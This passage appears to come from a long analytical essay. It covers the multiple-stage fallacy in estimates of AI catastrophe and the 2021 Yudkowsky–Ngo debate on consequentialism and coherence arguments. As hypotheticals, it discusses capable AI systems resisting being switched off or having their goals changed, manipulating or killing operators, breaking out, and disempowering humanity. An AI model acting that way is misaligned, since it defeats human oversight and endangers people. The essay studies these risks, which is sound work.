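or 36.5 per cent, nearly three times as much. With six stages the gap is far wider, at 26.6 per cent against 1.6.

There is nothing wrong with multiplication here, as defenders of staged estimates like to point out. The *chain rule* of probability is a theorem:

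P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In the example, the first stage has a 50 per cent chance. If it happens, the hidden factor is 90 per cent likely to be true, so the chance of the second stage is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. If both happen, the factor is almost 99 per cent likely to be true, and the third stage has an 89 per cent chance. Multiplying 50, 82 and 89 per cent gives 36.5 per cent again. The error is to keep using 50 per cent for the later stages instead of raising it on the assumption that the earlier ones happened.

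The same model fits Silver's case fairly well. A forecaster who believed in this kind of hidden factor and had seen Trump pass four stages would give him about an 81 per cent chance of passing the last two.

Soares argued more generally that if the first stages of a list come true in a world that usually surprises people, its author probably understood something about how events would unfold, and the probabilities of the later stages should be close to certainty. At some point they should be so extreme that splitting the claim further makes no difference.

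### Whether to give up the method

Even if people often estimate conditional probabilities badly, it does not follow that they should stop trying. Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, that is, that a person frozen after death would one day be revived. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman pointed out that each of his probabilities assumed that nothing earlier had gone wrong. For example, he had given a low probability to the worry that running a revived mind on a computer would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would have very cheap computers. He had left out other routes to revival because he thought them negligible. He had also decided in advance how high the probability would have to be for him to sign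 up, so he was not a sceptic looking for a low number.

Kaufman conceded that it is really hard to reason as if one had already seen several surprising things happen. He also had to correct his first version, which had so many categories of "other" failure that they added up to a 75 per cent chance of failing for unlisted reasons. But he noted that two examples could not show whether staged estimates do worse than the alternatives. Businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete a purchase by estimating how many get through each step, and he thought this worked much better than guessing the total. However, those businesses have plenty of data on each step, which nobody has for the steps to an AI catastrophe.

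Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims really are conjunctive, such as the claim that next New Year's Day a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. It would be a mistake to refuse to split that claim up. Carlsmith thinks the premises should show all the conjunction an argument really contains, and no more. Where a hidden factor links several premises, it should become a premise itself. In the Trump case, a good list would have included the premise that he was an unusually effective campaigner.

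Carlsmith then looked for such a factor in the AI argument. He suggested a very fast takeoff (a sudden jump in AI ability), civilization's general incompetence, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. But he could not see why the date at which APS systems arrive, the difficulty of aligning them and the quality of the world's response should have much to do with each other. If the main link between them is that Yudkowsky is right, much depends on how far to trust his judgement, and a list of premises cannot settle that. Carlsmith even offered a two-premise argument of this kind, in which superhuman AI arrives by 2070 and the people at MIRI are right about what happens next.

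He also thought that three premises were close to the minimum: the AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. A person can be unsure about each for different reasons, so listing them separately is hardly a trick to lower the final probability.

### Putting the conjunctions on the other side

In his appendix, Carlsmith also restated his premises as reasons for hope. Humanity survives if APS systems are not feasible by 2070, if safe ones are not much harder to build, or if the dangerous ones do not disempower everyone, and he put the chance that at least one of these holds at about 95 per cent. He meant this for readers who give any claim a low probability because doing so feels sceptical. Soares objected that the restatement keeps the same bias, because when any one of three things is enough for survival, giving each a 50 per cent chance yields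 an 87.5 per cent chance of survival.

He proposed instead an argument in which survival is the outcome that needs several things to go right. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and competently. Somebody trying to be modest might give these 50, 75 and 60 per cent, and then

0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.225

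so humanity has a 22.5 per cent chance of surviving. Soares said these were not his numbers. He wanted to show that a person with moderate opinions on every question can end up expecting survival or doom, depending on which outcome they split into parts.

Carlsmith found this argument helpful but pointed out that it depends on the claim that humanity needs all three things, which cannot be certain. For instance, a research community that is not especially competent might still solve an easy problem. If people are certain to survive when they get all three, and have a 30 per cent chance if they do not get all three, the probability of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46 per cent, rather than 22.5 per cent.

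Pessimists have a reason to treat survival as the outcome that requires several things to go right. If many developers can build such a system, humanity may need every one of them to hold back or build it safely. If ten developers each have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, and their chances are independent, the chance that all ten avoid it is only 35 per cent. But they would read the same research and might face the same laws, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, and 35 per cent is too low. The mistake Soares found in Carlsmith's estimate can therefore also make a pessimist's estimate of survival too low.

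A related error can make doom look too likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes somebody who lists many routes to an outcome, slightly overestimates the probability of each, and adds them up. If ten routes are each put at 5 per cent when the true figure is 1 per cent, the total comes to 50 per cent instead of about 10. According to the post, few people do this sum explicitly, and they more often say that the case for something is disjunctive and leave the overestimate implicit.

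### The argument continues

Years later Yudkowsky was still citing Carlsmith's report as an example of the fallacy. He complained in an online discussion that its 5 per cent estimate allowed only an 80 per cent chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Another participant agreed that the report committed the fallacy but said that Yudkowsky had misdescribed the second premise. That premise concerns strong incentives to build systems with all three APS properties, and people might try to build such systems without strong incentives. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

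A third person offered to bet against anyone who still gave the premise a 90 per cent probability, since companies were already spending far more than a billion dollars a year on agentic AI. The participant who had corrected Yudkowsky replied that by the time APS systems became feasible, some other kind of AI might be more competitive.

The dispute over the premise makes little difference to Carlsmith's answer, since raising the premise's probability from 80 to 100 per cent only raises his total from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent. The exchange also shows a benefit of decomposition. Because the premise was numbered and defined, Yudkowsky's critic could show in a few lines that Yudkowsky had misdescribed it.

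A longer exchange followed Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI in five stages. He gave a 10 per cent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, ordinary training has a 70 per cent chance of making them safe enough. If it fails, better methods have a 70 per cent chance of working. If those fail too, people have a 60 per cent chance of noticing the danger and shutting the systems down. And if they do not, there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI cannot defeat humanity anyway. The chance that all five protections fail is

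0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

or 2.6 per cent. He thought this was an insanely high risk to run, and wanted the world to do much more about it.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because he explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier protections had failed. He thought Silver's case was different, since a candidate who had won the early contests was obviously likely to win the later ones. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that people can say they are assuming the earlier protections failed and still not change their estimates enough. Harms focused on Bentham's Bulldog's remark that there was considerable uncertainty at each step if one took the *outside view*, judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out.

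Harms answered with a parody that splits surviving a century of superintelligence into surviving it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. A person who knows nothing specific about 2093 may feel that a 99 per cent chance of surviving that year is a reasonable outside view. Multiplying that chance over all hundred years gives a 63 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. But by 2093 people would have lived with superintelligence for decades, which should make them much more confident of surviving the next year.

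Harms's criticism is strongest where Bentham's Bulldog gives ordinary training and better methods the same 70 per cent chance of working. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than he thought, so the better methods are less likely to work too. Suppose any given method has a 95 per cent chance of working if alignment is easy and a 20 per cent chance if it is hard. The first method then has a 70 per cent chance overall if the odds are two to one that alignment is easy. Once that method has failed, there is an 89 per cent chance that alignment is hard, and a second method of the same quality has only a 28 per cent chance of working. With his other numbers unchanged, the risk rises from 2.6 to 6.2 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog could answer that the later methods would be better than the first, and that he had already allowed for its failure, but then he is putting a good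 deal of faith in research that nobody has done yet.

Harms also listed routes to disaster that the five stages omit. A single hostile AI might hold humanity to ransom even if most AIs were well behaved, and people might gradually be outcompeted and lose control. Bentham's Bulldog had considered deliberate misuse separately and gave it 8 per cent, more than three times his figure for misalignment. Harms also objected to the first stage because the book's title is a claim about what happens *if* anyone builds superintelligence, so the chance that nobody does is no argument against it. Removing that stage raises Bentham's Bulldog's figure for misalignment only from 2.6 to 2.9 per cent.

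In the same post, Harms attributed MIRI's pessimism to its years of looking for solutions and finding none, and said that Bentham's Bulldog knew almost nothing of that experience. This is close to the defence from tacit understanding, but Harms's case against the five stages does not depend on it, because the parody about 2093 works just as well if MIRI learned nothing from those years.

### Survival stories

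Three philosophers have since put the burden on the people who expect humanity to be fine. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one of the premises fails, and the three philosophers distinguish four ways in which that could happen:

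- *Technical plateau*: scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Each protection has its own difficulties. A ban, for example, would have to last for thousands of years, even though every country would be tempted to break it. Cappelen and colleagues define destruction to include a drastic fall in population or the loss of meaningful choice. It happens only if all four protections fail, so they multiply the probabilities that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

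If each of the four protections has a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance of doom is 6.25 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of doom is about 66 per cent, and if each has a 90 per cent chance, it is one in ten thousand. Cappelen and colleagues think the last estimate is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5 per cent. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance of working must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75 per cent chance to keep the risk no higher than 5 per cent.

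This argument has the opposite structure to the argument about survival that Soares had asked for, though the two may look alike. Survival in his invented example required three things to go right, while here any one of four is enough. The probability of doom is still the product of the probabilities of several failures, so middling answers still lower it towards one in sixteen, just as they lowered it in Carlsmith's version. A pessimist who suspects a common cause of failure, such as reckless competition between companies, will expect the four protections to fail together more often than multiplying a reader's separate guesses would imply.

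Dung points out that the four stories may not cover every way humanity could survive. For instance, many superhuman AIs might keep one another in check, even though humans could not disable any of them. Adding a fifth story called "anything else" would not help, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not thought of. Dung therefore treats the product of the four stories' failure probabilities as an upper bound on the chance of doom. He treats the product of premises like Carlsmith's as a lower bound, because it leaves out other routes to disaster. He recommends calculating both. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

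In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed in principle but doubted that they had missed much. They compared the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. After one has listed the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a babysitter who cancels, it would be odd if the friend stayed away for another reason. The comparison favours their position, because people know a great deal about why guests miss parties but have never seen a civilization survive superintelligence.

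Dung's bounds are also only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. A reader who ignores what the failures have in common will get an "upper bound" that is too low. If the reader has also forgotten some survival stories, the final figure could be too high or too low.

### An objection that anyone can check

These complaints are about arithmetic and framing, and a reader can check them without ever having designed a secure system. They give pessimists a good reason to distrust a low probability reached by multiplying premises, but they don't support a high one. They also don't apply to a list without probabilities, such as Erhardt's sixteen statements. When a list omits a factor that affects several premises, the usual fix is to add that factor to the list, which breaks the case into even more parts.

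Carlsmith and Soares also discuss a different kind of skill, forecasting. Carlsmith wrote that dividing an argument in the right places takes "discriminating taste", and Soares doubted that Carlsmith was good enough at making his later probabilities extreme. Forecasters can test these skills by comparing many past predictions with what happened.

Soares and Carlsmith would still have disagreed even with better arithmetic. Soares's main guess was that Carlsmith was so much more hopeful about alignment because he approached it from an angle that seemed foreign to Soares. Carlsmith's simpler explanation was that he gave the good answer a real chance on many questions where Soares was more than 90 per cent sure of the bad one, and that those chances added up.

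## The 2021 attempt to explain consequentialism to Richard Ngo

If Carlsmith approached alignment from an angle foreign to Soares, a pessimist could try to explain his own angle to someone who wanted to understand it. Yudkowsky tried this with Richard Ngo in September 2021, in a series of written conversations that Soares moderated. Ngo worked at OpenAI and expected alignment to be easier than Yudkowsky did.

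Ngo and Yudkowsky talked in a chatroom for several hours on 5 September and again on 8 September, while other researchers read along. MIRI later published the logs almost in full. Ngo was a very willing pupil. On the second day he offered to stop being sceptical and try to learn, and he wrote summaries of both conversations for Yudkowsky to correct.

Yudkowsky and Ngo spent much of their discussion on consequentialism, in Yudkowsky's own sense of the word. Yudkowsky asked readers not to describe anything in the logs as his main argument. He thought of consequentialism more as an obvious background fact, but many people got stuck on it.

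### What the word means

In ethics, consequentialism is the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. Yudkowsky uses the word for a property of processes: a consequentialist process selects actions by where they will lead. He described it to Ngo as a kind of search. Let *x* be a plan, *f(x)* what would happen if somebody carried it out, and *s* a function that scores what happens. The process looks for a plan that makes

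s(f(x))

high. It need not find the best plan, and it need not have feelings or put its goal into words.

A reader of the published log asked what the word meant, and the answers included an example from an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 2007. An experimenter locks food in a transparent box, locks the key to that box in a second transparent box, and so on through five boxes. Another series of five boxes leads to nothing. A chimpanzee choosing between two keys at the start can learn to work backwards from the food and take the right one.

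A cat probably does not plan like this, yet it catches mice from many different starting positions. Yudkowsky attributes this to evolution, and then to the cat's own successes and failures, which adjusted many small parts of its brain until they all pushed towards catching the mouse. Someone who inspected the neurons one by one might not find a search, because much of the searching happened earlier.

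He thinks any system able to change the world on purpose will contain this structure. In his view, humanity survives only if the first people with a very powerful AI use it to stop everyone else from building a more dangerous one. His usual example of a large enough act is releasing self-replicating microscopic machines that melt every graphics processor on Earth. The example only illustrates how powerful the AI would have to be. He does not recommend it, and he told Ngo that the act he really had in mind would be easier to align. Nobody could do anything on that scale by following a rulebook, because the world is so complicated that a rulebook good enough to replace judgement would need an unmanageable number of instructions of the form "if you observe this, do that". A system that models the world and searches for actions can be far more compact.

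In notes he wrote after the second conversation, Soares restated the argument using the example of a plan to get rich by founding a company. For the plan to work almost every time, whatever the competition does, it must include ways of noticing trouble and getting back on course. Soares compared such a plan to a laser that refocuses itself in fog and finds its way round mirrors. If people try to switch off a system carrying out such a plan, or to change its goal, they are another obstacle, and the features that make the plan work will tend to defeat them too. The argument leaves open what the system's goal is.

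Neither man claimed this was strictly necessary. Yudkowsky kept changing "will" to "by default" in Ngo's summaries. He said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He expects the first methods anyone finds to lack such refinements and thinks there will be too little time to find better ones.

The argument contains two claims. The first, that a plan which reliably achieves something difficult has to correct its course, is close to true by definition. The second is that training will produce a general searcher before it produces enough narrow tricks to do the same work. This is a prediction about training, and the definition does not support it.

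### Red cars, theorems and science

Ngo suggested early on that people might build AI that understands the world much better than humans do but is much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky replied that solving hard intellectual problems and taking over the world are related in much the same way as driving red cars and driving blue ones. The two driving tasks have so much in common that it is very hard to train a system to drive red cars well without making it at least nearly able to drive blue ones. A developer may get the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but the ability will still be there, or nearly there.

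The analogy is easy to follow, but it only illustrates the claim. Everyone knows that paint makes no difference to driving, whereas Ngo doubted that scientific ability and the pursuit of goals are so closely related.

Ngo thought, for example, that an AI might become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals outside mathematics. Yudkowsky partly agreed. Human mathematicians pursue goals all the time, since they prove small theorems on the way to large ones, but he thought a machine might get a long way by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns and searching through them. They continued the argument in comments on an essay Ngo wrote later that month, where Yudkowsky said he was fine with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. If a machine-checkable proof could save the world, he would have wanted everyone to work on that at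 once.

Yudkowsky thought science was different from proving theorems, and asked Ngo to predict why. Ngo guessed that humans have to read and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky said that was one factor. Ngo then guessed that science needs a lot of knowledge about the real world. Yudkowsky said that was one way of putting the second factor, which was that a scientist makes up hypotheses about the world, so an AI scientist has to model it. He added a third, that a scientist designs experiments and so has to search for arrangements of things that will have informative effects.

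Ngo replied that this comes in degrees. A file of particle collider results is very different from what a creature with a body sees and hears, and an AI could perhaps learn from the file while knowing almost nothing about itself. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the facilities needed to do it at all, just as asking for one mRNA vaccine in the 16th century would be asking for nearly as much as asking for a million.

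By this point Ngo could state his assumption that an AI can have a limited ability to plan its effects on the world, and that its training data may determine how much. For example, developers might train an AI on experiments that last hours or days. It could be brilliant over that period but forget what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky answered that the language model Transformer-XL had learned from passages of around 380 tokens (fragments of text) and then coped with passages of about 4,000. This tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo. Yudkowsky said that, having seen it, he would not be surprised by a hundredfold increase.

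They had reached the question of how far abilities extend beyond the training that produced them. People can investigate that by training and testing systems, and neither man seems to have had trouble following the other.

### The homework

On 8 September Yudkowsky began by saying how hard the idea is to explain. He felt as if he were arguing with inventors of perpetual motion machines. Whenever he refuted a design, its inventor came back with a more complicated one, until the mistake was too complicated for the inventor to follow the refutation.

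Yudkowsky also borrowed a story from the physicist Richard Feynman about students in Brazil who had learned that light becomes polarised when it reflects off "a medium with an index", but did not realise that this applied to sunlight reflecting off water. He used the phrase "look at the water" when he thought Ngo was missing something obvious.

Yudkowsky compared seeing consequentialism to seeing that the order of addition doesn't matter. One child understands from 1 + 2 = 2 + 1 that this holds for every number, while another has to see it with apples and then again with money. He thought he had an unusual talent for this kind of understanding, so most people would need more exercises than he had. When he and Ngo returned to the problem a week later, in their third conversation, he said he did not know what homework to prescribe.

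But he did explain how he had learned the idea himself. Two examples of powerful optimization, human intelligence and natural selection, had not been enough. Then he wrote an unpublished story about time travel in a universe where history has to be consistent. The time loop in the story could only exist if events led back to its own beginning, so events happened that way, although no mind arranged them. The people who built the time machine died because they would otherwise have stopped the loop. This third example finally made the general idea clear to him.

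That account implies teaching people with several cases that have little in common except their structure. Yudkowsky also had in mind an exercise in which he would ask somebody to design an agent that lets people press its off switch without trying to make them press it, and then show how each design fails. He feared that the student would blame the mathematics in the exercise and propose an agent that did without it. The logs contain no record of Ngo working through either kind of exercise, so they provide no evidence about whether the exercises would have worked.

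### Water that is not wet

Ngo then said that the part of the brain that recognises objects does not seem to pursue goals, and asked why a planning system couldn't be just as free of consequentialism about which plans it outputs.

Yudkowsky asked Ngo to predict his reply. Ngo guessed that people would train the planner by giving feedback on its plans, and so would get one that looks for good feedback rather than good plans. Yudkowsky accepted this as one possible answer but had a simpler one. He argued that a plan is a path through time to some outcome, so anything that selects plans because they work is already doing what he means by consequentialism. On this view, Ngo was asking for a contradiction, a planner of this kind that is not consequentialist.

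Ngo responded by distinguishing two kinds of system. The first works out what would achieve a goal in an imaginary situation and writes down the answer. The second pursues a goal in the situation it is really in. Yudkowsky agreed that the first kind makes sense and might be somewhat safer, but said it turns into the second kind if somebody describes the real world to it as the imaginary situation and connects its output to something that can act. Soares pointed out that describing a plan still differs from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed, but wanted Ngo to notice that a single line of code could remove the difference.

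One suggestion was that training might at least produce a planner that spends 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if a system can design microscopic machines, 1 per cent of its thinking is enough to kill its operators.

Ngo accepted much of this for extremely capable systems, but he was asking about the first ones that could do research beyond human ability. He argued that people stray from pure goal-seeking in many ways, partly shaped by their culture, and that early AIs might also stray, in directions their developers had chosen. Yudkowsky thought such quirks already begin to fade among the smartest humans, citing John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped develop utility theory. A reader objected that von Neumann overate all his life, was terrified of dying, and drove so recklessly that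 he supposedly wrecked a car every year. If so, a person can do a great deal of first-rate science without managing his own life very consistently.

### Paths through time

In the third conversation Yudkowsky tried plainer language, and spoke of "navigating a path through time". He also suggested the exercise of draining money from inconsistent choosers, having given Ngo a simple example the week before. A trader trades five apples for something on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then swaps the oranges for four apples, ending up one apple short. Someone who has found many losses of this kind is supposed to see that an agent can avoid them all only by weighing outcomes, and the chances of reaching them, consistently.

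Ngo asked about an agent that turns down money because of a concept such as honour. Yudkowsky thought an observer might see the concept as helping to steer towards a destination, even if the agent never thinks of it that way. Ngo objected that people often don't think of their concepts that way, as with the instinct not to kill. Yudkowsky considered this a defect in people's understanding of themselves, not an exception to the structure. He said he could work out in a few seconds how such a case was navigating time, whereas other people thought this happened only when somebody consciously asked what the consequences would be.

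Yudkowsky knew that seeing consequentialism everywhere made him sound like someone who blames capitalism for everything wrong with the world. He thought people heard him that way because they had never used a deep generalisation that really worked, and he wrote at this point that conveying the real source of his knowledge "feels doomed". The comparison with capitalism is a fair worry. If a concept covers honour, cats and time machines, and apparent exceptions are put down to poor self-knowledge, an outsider needs some way to tell whether it rules anything out.

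After the logs appeared, a reader asked what it could mean for a system to narrow down history, since only one history happens. The reader argued that the other possibilities must exist either in the minds of observers or in the system's deliberations. Yudkowsky told the reader to forget about "consequentialists" as a kind of system and to start with anything that is powerful at bringing about outcomes. He said people should understand the work before the engines that do it.

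He had made a similar point to Ngo, asking him to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no personality or desires. If killing its operators would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and any sufficiently strong search for ways to make more paperclips may find it. This is probably the clearest version of the idea in all the conversations, because it removes everything a reader might mistake for the source of the danger.

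The advice helps less with Ngo's objection, which was about whether people could train an engine that does useful work in a limited way. Yudkowsky conceded in the same reply that when a human does such work and nothing terrible happens, you have to look at the human to see why. He added that more general systems would not reproduce those special circumstances.

### Whether ignorance makes abilities look separate

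When direct explanation was going badly on the first day, Yudkowsky tried an argument that did not require Ngo to see the structure. He said that people who don't know what theorem proving involves will think it has little to do with, say, manipulating other people. If they learned what the two have in common, the abilities would seem harder to separate. They can foresee this without knowing the details, so they should correct for it now. By the same reasoning, as long as Ngo did not know what science and taking over the world had in common, he would overestimate how good an AI could get at science without also becoming able to take over the world.

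Ngo replied that ignorance also produces the opposite mistake, since people who don't know how various human abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed at once, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears, or the separate parts of the brain that serve them, would too readily assume that anything able to see could also hear.

The history of AI has examples of both mistakes. Yudkowsky recalled a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training for each of many domains. GPT-3 then learned a wide range of language tasks with a fairly simple design, and generalised even more than Yudkowsky had argued AI would. In the other direction, Ngo observed in his later essay that people once considered chess the pinnacle of human reasoning, but the program that mastered it was useless for almost everything else.

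A small calculation shows what Yudkowsky's argument needs. Suppose that Ngo thinks it equally likely that theorem proving and manipulation use the same machinery or different machinery. If it is the same, the chance of getting a superb theorem prover that cannot manipulate anyone is 20 per cent. If it is different, the chance is 80 per cent. His estimate should be

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5

or 50 per cent. Learning the truth will move it to 20 or to 80, and he cannot tell in advance which. This holds in general. The average of the estimates a person expects to reach, weighted by how likely each one is, has to equal the present estimate. Anyone who foresees a move in one direction on average has made a mistake already.

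Yudkowsky's argument is therefore effective against people who believe that the machinery is mostly shared but have failed to adjust for it. Such people may be common, since it is easy to overlook what one cannot describe. But Ngo had not granted that the machinery was mostly shared. If he took Yudkowsky's word for it and became 90 per cent sure, his estimate would fall to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26 per cent. This would be a reasonable way to learn from an expert, but Ngo would first need grounds for thinking that Yudkowsky was one. So the argument, which was meant to get round the difficulty of conveying the insight, depends on trust in the person who has it.

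### Attempts to make the idea exact

Yudkowsky had an easier time explaining consequentialism to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had reviewed the first Ngo log in *Practically-A-Book Review* (2022). In a later chatroom conversation, Yudkowsky said that GPT-2, an early language model, was far less consequentialist than a human. Alexander was puzzled, because GPT-2 seemed to have the goal of imitating text and to pursue it very consistently.

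Yudkowsky answered that a blender may be very good at blending apples without having that as a goal. But he would say it had some consequentialism in it if, in several different houses, it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the kitchen counter, stuck wires into an electrical socket to burn open the door of wherever the owner kept the fruit, grabbed some apples and blended them. It would have reached much the same outcome from different starting points, which would be very unlikely if nothing were steering it. Alexander replied that he understood.

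The example comes close to a testable definition. One could put the blender in a thousand kitchens and compare how often the apples end up blended with how often that would happen if it moved at random. Alex Flint, an alignment researcher, has proposed a similar definition: an optimizing system tends to reach a small set of states from a much larger set of starting states, even when something disturbs it. A marble in a bowl meets this definition, as do many other things that nobody fears. The imaginary blender is alarming because it gets past so many kinds of obstacles.

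Alexander also asked about AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Yudkowsky said that it was consequentialist, since it searches through possible moves, but only about a very narrow subject. Alexander then asked whether it was about as consequentialist as a system with its general abilities could be. Yudkowsky replied with a drawn-out "maybe" and added that a machine that played equally well by brute-force search would be a purer case. So the concept comes in degrees and has at least two dimensions, the purity of the search and the breadth of its subject. Its boundaries are vague, but no vaguer than those of many useful concepts.

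A more mathematical attempt uses *expected utility*. An agent maximises expected utility if it picks the action *a* with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *U(o)* is how much the agent wants an outcome *o*, *P(o | a)* is the probability of that outcome if it takes the action, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Yudkowsky told Ngo that a dozen mathematical "spotlights" point at this one structure. According to the *coherence argument* based on them, an agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility will sometimes choose a course that is worse by its own standards, like the trader with the apples. On this argument, advanced AI will not make such blunders, so it will behave like a maximiser.

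Several people have criticised this argument. The Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page lists a post by Rohin Shah whose title denies that such arguments entail goal-directed behaviour, and one by Katja Grace whose title says that they imply a force towards it. Shah objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can score entire histories of the universe. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch perfectly maximises a function that gives full marks to the history in which it twitches in exactly that way. This example is awkward for the mathematical version of Yudkowsky's idea, because he had told Ngo that the alternative to steering towards outcomes was to lie on the ground twitching at random. A defender can reply that the argument is about ordinary goods such as apples, which the twitching robot does not accumulate, but the argument then assumes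 that the agent wants such goods.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, disputes a different part of the argument. By the best-known theorem, from von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent's preferences fit the formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The theorem does not show that agents that violate the axioms lose anything. Thornley concentrates on *completeness*, the axiom that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

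Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose the egg. But the dollar may well make no difference, and then she has a gap in her preferences that completeness forbids. The standard argument against such gaps is that they cost her money. She starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album because she does not prefer either, and then swaps the album for the egg alone for the same reason, which leaves her a dollar poorer.

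But she didn't have to make the second swap. Thornley points out that she can adopt a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She would then keep the album, and no series of trades of this kind could exploit her. The rule never makes her act against her preferences, as long as they are transitive and she can see which trades are coming. So a capable agent could avoid such losses without maximising expected utility. Another philosopher, Adam Bales, also concludes that the argument from avoiding exploitation fails, though he thinks we can learn something about modelling advanced AI from how it fails.

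Some readers accused Thornley of attacking a definition of "coherence theorem" that Yudkowsky did not use. They said Yudkowsky meant the looser claim that an agent which avoids a particular kind of self-defeating behaviour will be consistent in a corresponding way. That claim may be true, but without further assumptions it doesn't imply that the agent has a single utility function.

The criticisms do not affect the simpler idea of a search over paths through time. A woman who cannot choose between the egg and the album could still plan a burglary to get both. The criticisms matter more for the claim that a capable AI will resist people who try to switch it off, since an agent with gaps in its preferences might have no preference about when that happens. Yudkowsky does not seem to regard the theorems as premises. When people look one up and object to its conditions, he thinks they have made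 a mistake that he cannot remember coming close to making himself. But Yudkowsky had to write the argument out, rather than rely on the intuition alone, before Thornley could find an assumption in it that anyone can examine.

### Why Ngo was not convinced

Yudkowsky's explanation is that the idea is a skill, which Ngo could not pick up without the exercises. This fits the story of how the third example made it clear to him, and it fits Ngo's wrong prediction of his answer about planning systems. But much of the idea can evidently be put into words. Soares explained it in a few pages, and Yudkowsky wrote "GOOD ANALOGY" beside the passage about the laser, although he added that he already knew why it was true. Soares had worked with Yudkowsky for years, so his success in writing the idea down does not show that a newcomer could have learned it from the same pages.

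Perhaps the concept is too vague to convey. The comments on the first log offer some evidence for this. One reader could not see why it would be unsafe to ask an AI for plans that work if somebody carries them out, and asked for the argument in other words. People who agreed with Yudkowsky gave several different, though compatible, arguments. One was that nobody can specify such a powerful wish without leaving out something important. Another was that the plan might be a booby trap, or that the AI might break out while it was still thinking. People usually learn difficult things through patient discussion of particular points, and the original reader moved towards the pessimists' view after a long exchange about whether an AI could learn human values as easily as it learns facts.

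The format did not help. Yudkowsky admitted that he often looked evasive because he had come with things to say and Ngo had come with questions. The first session ended at half past eleven at night for Ngo. Yudkowsky asked several times for a more concrete discussion, and was surprised afterwards at how badly he had followed his own request. Alexander said he was trying to trudge through the logs. One reader thought Yudkowsky was basically right but had argued poorly, and no77e, in *no77e's Shortform*, complained that better methods could have left everyone with a short and precise account of the disagreement. Alexander's own conversation with Yudkowsky gives this complaint some support. Alexander asked specific questions from a prepared list, and at one point he noticed his own mistake of treating evolution and childhood as a single learning process.

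Yudkowsky also left out some of the content on purpose. Ngo wrote in his essay that Yudkowsky had no detailed account of what separates human thinking from that of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky replied that he did have a more detailed picture, but that the world would not benefit if he won the debate by correctly listing what existing systems lacked. Such a list would help people build the thing he feared. Secret knowledge is not tacit, but the effect on the listener is the same, because he has to take the missing argument on trust.

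The most likely explanation is that Ngo understood most of the idea but doubted that it applied to the systems that mattered. He had thought about coherence since at least 2019, when he broadly sided with Shah. In the second conversation, he summarized Yudkowsky's view as being that an AI able to solve very hard problems would need a general and flexible search, which would make it hard to confine to safe topics. Soares thought the summary was good, and Yudkowsky objected only to the word "need". In the margins of his essay, Ngo told another researcher, Beth Barnes, how Yudkowsky would probably answer her. Soares guessed that Ngo understood the argument about lasers, and perhaps accepted it, but did not believe that saving the world required a laser.

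Ngo's essay set out the doubt in full. He expected AI systems that were still far from general to become superhuman at programming, many office jobs and much of science. Human brains are very similar to those of chimpanzees, and the two species separated too recently for evolution to have redesigned how humans think. Ngo inferred that humans owe their success to smaller adaptations and accumulated culture. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so they should not get a sudden gain from it later, and people would have time to study intermediate systems. Barnes objected that predicting the world may be more similar to influencing it than living among chimpanzees is to doing science.

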